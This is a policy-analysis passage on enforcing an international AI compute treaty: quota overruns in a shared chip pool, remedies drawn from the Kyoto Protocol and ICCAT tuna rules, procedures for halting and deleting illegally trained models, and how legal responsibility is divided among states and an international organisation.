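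The four states also do 2.1×10^26 FLOP of training a year outside the pool, 46% of their total, which even a perfect ledger for the pool would not record. If A's meters at home were accurate only to within 30%, its count there could be off by 0.45×10^26 FLOP, nearly twice what it has left under its quota. The home data centres need the same declarations, meters and reconciliation as the pool, or users who want to hide work will move it there.

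Undeclared chips are a harder problem. Koopmanschap and Barten think that monitoring known facilities remains feasible even under a low compute limit, but that finding hidden ones becomes unworkable sooner as the limit falls. They report that Epoch AI had located facilities holding only 15% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips, although it looked only for large sites and could trace most of the other chips to an owner. The pool's 20,000 chips are about a thousandth of the world total.

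## Correcting overruns and assigning responsibility

If C finishes a year 0.3×10^26 FLOP over its quota, it can make up for this by training less later, but later cuts can't correct a breach of the run limit. Suppose the institutes in A, B and C finish their joint model of 1.2×10^25 FLOP before anyone adds up the compute from each stage. They have exceeded the limit by 0.02×10^26 FLOP, which is less than 1% of A's yearly quota. A could give up that much quota with little effect, and the institutes would still have the model.

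### Kyoto's deduction and Canada's exit

In 2005 the members of the Kyoto Protocol adopted a penalty for countries that exceeded their emission limits for 2008 to 2012. Under the UNFCCC's published compliance rules, such a country would lose 1.3 tonnes from its next limit for every tonne of excess, with the extra 0.3 working like interest on a loan. It would have three months to submit a plan for meeting that next limit, and it couldn't sell emission rights until the protocol's enforcement branch reinstated it.

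A country could keep buying emission rights until 100 days after the deadline for reviewing its final figures, and the penalty applied only after that. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that nine of the 36 countries that took full part had emitted more than they promised. All nine complied once they counted the rights they had acquired, so none faced the 1.3-times penalty. Rights were plentiful because the countries' combined emissions were 2.4 billion tonnes a year below their limits. Shishlov and colleagues estimate "hot air", surplus rights that owed little to climate policy, at 2.2 billion.

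The penalty might not have worked if a country had exceeded its limit. In 2005 governments hadn't yet negotiated the limits for the next period, so a country facing a deduction could have held out for a looser limit to absorb it. The penalty's legal force was also doubtful. Article 18 of the protocol lets members adopt "binding consequences" only by amendment (Climate Action Network, 2021), and they had adopted the penalty by an ordinary decision.

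Canada avoided the question by withdrawing from the Kyoto Protocol. It had promised to cut its emissions to 6% below their 1990 level, according to the Toronto Star's *Hitting Bottom* (2011). In December 2011, with emissions far above that level, it gave a year's notice. The environment minister, Peter Kent, said that meeting the target would mean drastic cuts or sending $14 billion to other countries, according to a statement printed in Maclean's *Canada out of Kyoto*. He was apparently describing the cost of buying emission rights. The protocol imposed no fines, though some reports called the sum a penalty. JURIST's *Canada court finds decision to withdraw from Kyoto Protocol legal* (2012) reports that a Canadian court later held that the cabinet could withdraw without Parliament's approval.

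The withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, 16 days before the commitment period ended. When a compliance panel wrote to Canada in February 2012 about its likely breach, Canada replied that it would no longer be a member when anyone assessed its compliance. UNFCCC's *Canada's withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol* (2014) explains that, under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state that withdraws no longer has to perform the treaty but keeps obligations already created "through the execution of the treaty". It is unclear what that phrase covers. The enforcement branch discussed Canada's case in 2013 and couldn't agree even on whether to consider it.

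A compute treaty could include a clause like the one in the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea that holds a departing state to the financial and contractual obligations it incurred as a member. Yearly accounts would also help, because if withdrawal takes twelve months, as in Scher and colleagues' draft, the agency will close at least one set of accounts while the state is still a member.

That draft also requires a departing state to hand over its large chip clusters or disable them under supervision. Scher and colleagues found no withdrawal rule this demanding in earlier treaties and acknowledge that sanctions didn't stop North Korea's nuclear programme after it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The pool makes the rule easier to apply to C, whose chips are all in H, but A has enough chips at home to carry on alone.

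### Payback in tuna fisheries

Fisheries bodies deduct overruns sooner. Under an ICCAT rule for Atlantic bluefin tuna and North Atlantic swordfish, a member that exceeds its catch limit loses the excess from its limit in the next management period. If it exceeds the limit in two consecutive periods, the commission can raise the deduction to at least 125% of the excess and, if necessary, recommend that other members restrict imports of that fish from it. For bigeye tuna, ICCAT made the deduction two years after the catch, so an excess in 2018 reduced the limit for 2020.

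The lower rate for a first overrun suits honest mistakes, which will be common when meters are accurate only to within 10%. Stopping chip sales to a state that overruns repeatedly would be the compute equivalent of an import restriction.

Payback loses much of its effect if a member that owes quota can get new quota elsewhere. When ICCAT raised the total catch limit for bluefin and gave Senegal an allocation, the European industry association Europêche complained that Senegal had serious compliance problems with its tropical tuna quota. Europêche had an interest in objecting, because its members were giving up part of their own share. Still, a compute treaty could reasonably refuse extra quota to a state that still has an overrun to repay.

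### C's debt

At Kyoto's rate, C's excess of 0.3 would lead to a deduction of 0.39 (all amounts are in units of 10^26 FLOP). C's yearly quota is 0.2, so it would have to stop training for a year and would still owe 0.19, nearly all of the following year's quota. For A, the same deduction would be 13% of one year's quota.

Kyoto's limits covered five years, which made a deduction easier to absorb. Over five years C's quota would be 1.0, and a single excess of 0.3 would leave it 0.61 for the next five. But C's overrun isn't a single accident, because its share of the pool exceeds its quota every year. If it kept using its full share, the debt would grow like this:

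| Year | Quota after deduction | Use | Excess | Deduction from next year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 2 | −0.19 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
| 3 | −0.70 | 0.50 | 1.20 | 1.56 |

By the end of the third year, C would owe almost eight years' quota. It would probably withdraw, as Canada did, or stay and never make up the overrun.

The surcharge may also be unnecessary. If the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, the 0.3 that C gives up next year could do as much as 0.9 does this year. C would then lose more capability by repaying one for one than it gained from the overrun. A state racing a rival might still think the early start worth that loss, which is a reason to keep a surcharge for repeated overruns.

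The next table compares the ways to deal with C's first overrun.

| Remedy | C's training in the following year | Still owed after that year |
|---|---|---|
| Deduct 0.39 at once | 0 | 0.19 |
| Suspend C from the pool for a year, with no deduction | 0 | 0 |
| Deduct 0.39 over five years | 0.12 | 0.31 |
| Let C buy permits after the year ends | 0.20 | 0 |
| Refuse C's jobs once it has used its quota | 0.20 | 0, because no excess arises |

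Suspension is simple to enforce, but C would leave only 0.2 of quota unused, so 0.1 of the excess would never be made up. Suspension is also unfair because C has no other computers, while A could move urgent jobs to its own data centres.

Spreading the debt over five years lets C's researchers keep working, but leaves them barely enough quota each year to train one model at the run limit. The agency would have to set the instalments when the debt arises, because otherwise C could ask for another extension every year.

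A buying period like Kyoto's would work in this example, but C would still depend on A's spare quota, and A could raise its price as the deadline approached.

The cap is the best of these remedies for the pool because every job goes through one booking system. Governments have no similar way to stop a country's emissions when it reaches its limit, or to stop a fishing boat far out at sea. The operator could reserve quota for each job before it starts and refuse any job that C can't cover with quota or permits. That leaves small overruns from measurement errors, or from compute that the agency later moves to C's account. If C finished 0.02 over, it could easily make that up from the next year's quota. The states' own data centres need the same cap, or A could overrun at home.

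### After a run passes the limit

When a training run is producing an illegal model, the agency has to act within hours. Scher and colleagues' draft requires a party that discovers a run above the limit to report it and halt it, and the run may resume only with the technical body's approval. The draft's general complaints procedure is slower. It gives the accused state 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to explain. The pool can perform about 10^24 FLOP in 36 hours and 3.4×10^24 in five days, which is a third of the run limit. The job should therefore stop before the agency hears any dispute about it.

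The agency and the operator could work in this order:

1. **Halt the job.** The operator stops it, closes the user's outside connections and keeps the logs. A model of 200 gigabytes can leave over a 10-gigabit link in under three minutes, so closing the connections is as urgent as stopping the chips. If the operator refuses, H disconnects the power.
2. **Secure the checkpoints.** Inspectors take control of every saved version of the weights, including those from below the limit. They need these files to find out when the run crossed it.
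3. **Find every copy.** The register shows which files left the pool and which later models started from them. Inspectors also have to look at backups, users' own machines and any model that learned from the illegal one's output.
4. **Decide what happens to the weights.** The agency orders deletion or supervised custody.
5. **Check other sites.** The same users may have run another stage elsewhere, so inspectors examine their jobs in other data centres and look for unexplained chip time.

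Under Scher and colleagues' draft, a state must grant access to a suspected site within 24 hours of a call for a challenge inspection. In the meantime, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. But the United States and China must both agree to the inspection, and no state has to accept more than 20 a year, which may be too few if a model has spread to many users.

No search can prove that every copy of the model is gone, so interviews and protection for whistleblowers may be more useful than another inspection of the pool. The agency could also give data centres the model's fingerprint so that they would refuse to run or train the model, although this would stop only exact copies.

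### Deletion or custody

An illegally trained model should normally be deleted. As long as it exists, somebody may steal it, and its owners will lobby to get it back. If it were kept, future users would also see that an illegal run can end in a usable model after a delay.

The agency should wait before deleting the model's weights. They are the best evidence of what happened, and researchers may need them to test the model's abilities if a copy is missing. The accused state may also be right that the agency miscounted. Under Kyoto's rules, a country had 45 days to appeal on the ground that it had been denied due process, and the penalty stood in the meantime. Members could send a case back to the enforcement branch only by a three-quarters vote. An order to halt a run could likewise stand during an appeal, but deletion can't be undone. The agency should therefore hold the weights, encrypted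 with keys that no partner has, until the appeal is over, and then delete them by a fixed date.

The partners can keep some of their work after an overrun. In the case of the three institutes, B can keep its version, which was legal at 8×10^24 FLOP. A developer that exceeded the limit by 2% because of a measurement error could return to its last lawful checkpoint and lose little work. In both cases the compute still counts against the quotas, since the chips performed it.

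Scher and colleagues list further measures against a state that breaks their agreement, including more monitoring, loss of AI hardware and sanctions. As a last resort, other parties could sabotage or destroy the equipment. Deleting a model is not on the list. A compute treaty should explicitly include deletion, because taking away the chips leaves the weights usable on other machines.

### Who answers for the run?

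The state whose account the agency debits is usually responsible for a quota overrun or, if a group shares the quota, the member that exceeded its level. Responsibility for an illegal run is harder to assign because several parties could have prevented it. A's institute may have ordered the run, while H hosted the building and an international organisation operated the machine.

General international law has some rules for assigning responsibility. The International Law Commission, a UN body of lawyers, drafts and codifies international law. Its *Responsibility of international organizations* (2011) covers wrongful acts by organisations and the role states play in them. Part Five of the Centre for International Law's *2011 Draft Articles on the Responsibility of International Organizations* (2011) deals with the role of states.

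Members of an organisation aren't automatically responsible for what it does. Under Article 61, a member state is responsible if it takes advantage of the organisation's powers over a subject to avoid its own obligation, by causing the organisation to do what the state itself may not do. This applies even if the organisation broke no obligation of its own. Under Article 62, a member is also responsible if it has accepted responsibility towards the injured party or led that party to rely on its responsibility.

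The UN General Assembly took note of these articles in December 2011 and annexed them to a resolution, according to *The Articles on the Responsibility of International Organisations*. They aren't a treaty, but a tribunal may apply an article it considers customary law. However, the Commission both codified existing rules and developed new ones, and it had little practice to go on for several of the articles.

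Some lawyers also doubt how far rules written for states suit organisations. *International Organizations Are Definitely Not States* (Pellet, 2013) opens with Ian Brownlie's warning against "facile analogues" between the two. During the International Law Commission's debate, one member stressed that organisations, unlike states, have no general competence. The pool's organisation would have only the powers its founders gave it.

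### When a majority votes for an unlawful run

Suppose the pool's organisation has a council in which A has 50% of the votes, B 30% and C 20%, matching their shares of pool time. H can speak but not vote. All three user states vote to train a model using 2×10^25 FLOP. H objects, but the operator carries out the decision.

Article 61 fits A well because the organisation has power over training in the pool, A used its vote to bring about the run, and A would have broken the treaty by doing the same thing at home. B and C have a better defence. A needed only one of them for a majority, so each can say that the run would have gone ahead without its vote. It is uncertain whether a tribunal would accept this defence, but if it did, a larger majority would leave fewer states responsible.

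Intention also matters, because the Commission's commentary treats circumvention as deliberate. If A had hidden an earlier training stage, so that C believed it was voting for a run of 9×10^24 FLOP, C probably wouldn't be responsible under Article 61.

H's objection did not cause the overrun, but the treaty still forbids H from allowing illegal runs within its jurisdiction. Whether H failed in that duty depends on whether the founding agreement let it disconnect the power. If the organisation never joined the treaty, it may have broken no rule, since an organisation answers only for its own obligations.

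A treaty can avoid most of these arguments with specific rules, which take priority over the general articles. The founding agreement should bind the organisation to the run limit and make any vote for an illegal run void, so that the operator has to refuse it. Responsibility could then follow each party's own part in the breach:

| Party | When it answers for an illegal run |
|---|---|
| User state | Its users ordered the run or hid an earlier stage, and it failed to prevent this |
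| Member that voted for the run | Always, if it knew the planned total, even if its vote wasn't needed |
| Host state | It knew of the run, had the right to stop it and didn't |
| Pool's organisation | Its operator skipped the register check, ignored a halt order or carried out a void vote |

When more than one row applies to the same run, each party should be fully responsible for halting it and handing over copies. If each had to do only its share, A could delete its copy and leave C's untouched. Investigation costs are easier to divide. The organisation has little money that didn't come from the partners, so they could split its part by pool time, with A paying half.

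Sometimes the agency will be at fault, for instance if its register understates a parent model's total and the agency therefore approves a job that exceeds the limit. Users who declared everything correctly shouldn't face a penalty, and the agency might return the quota they used on the lost part of the run, but they would still have to give up the model.
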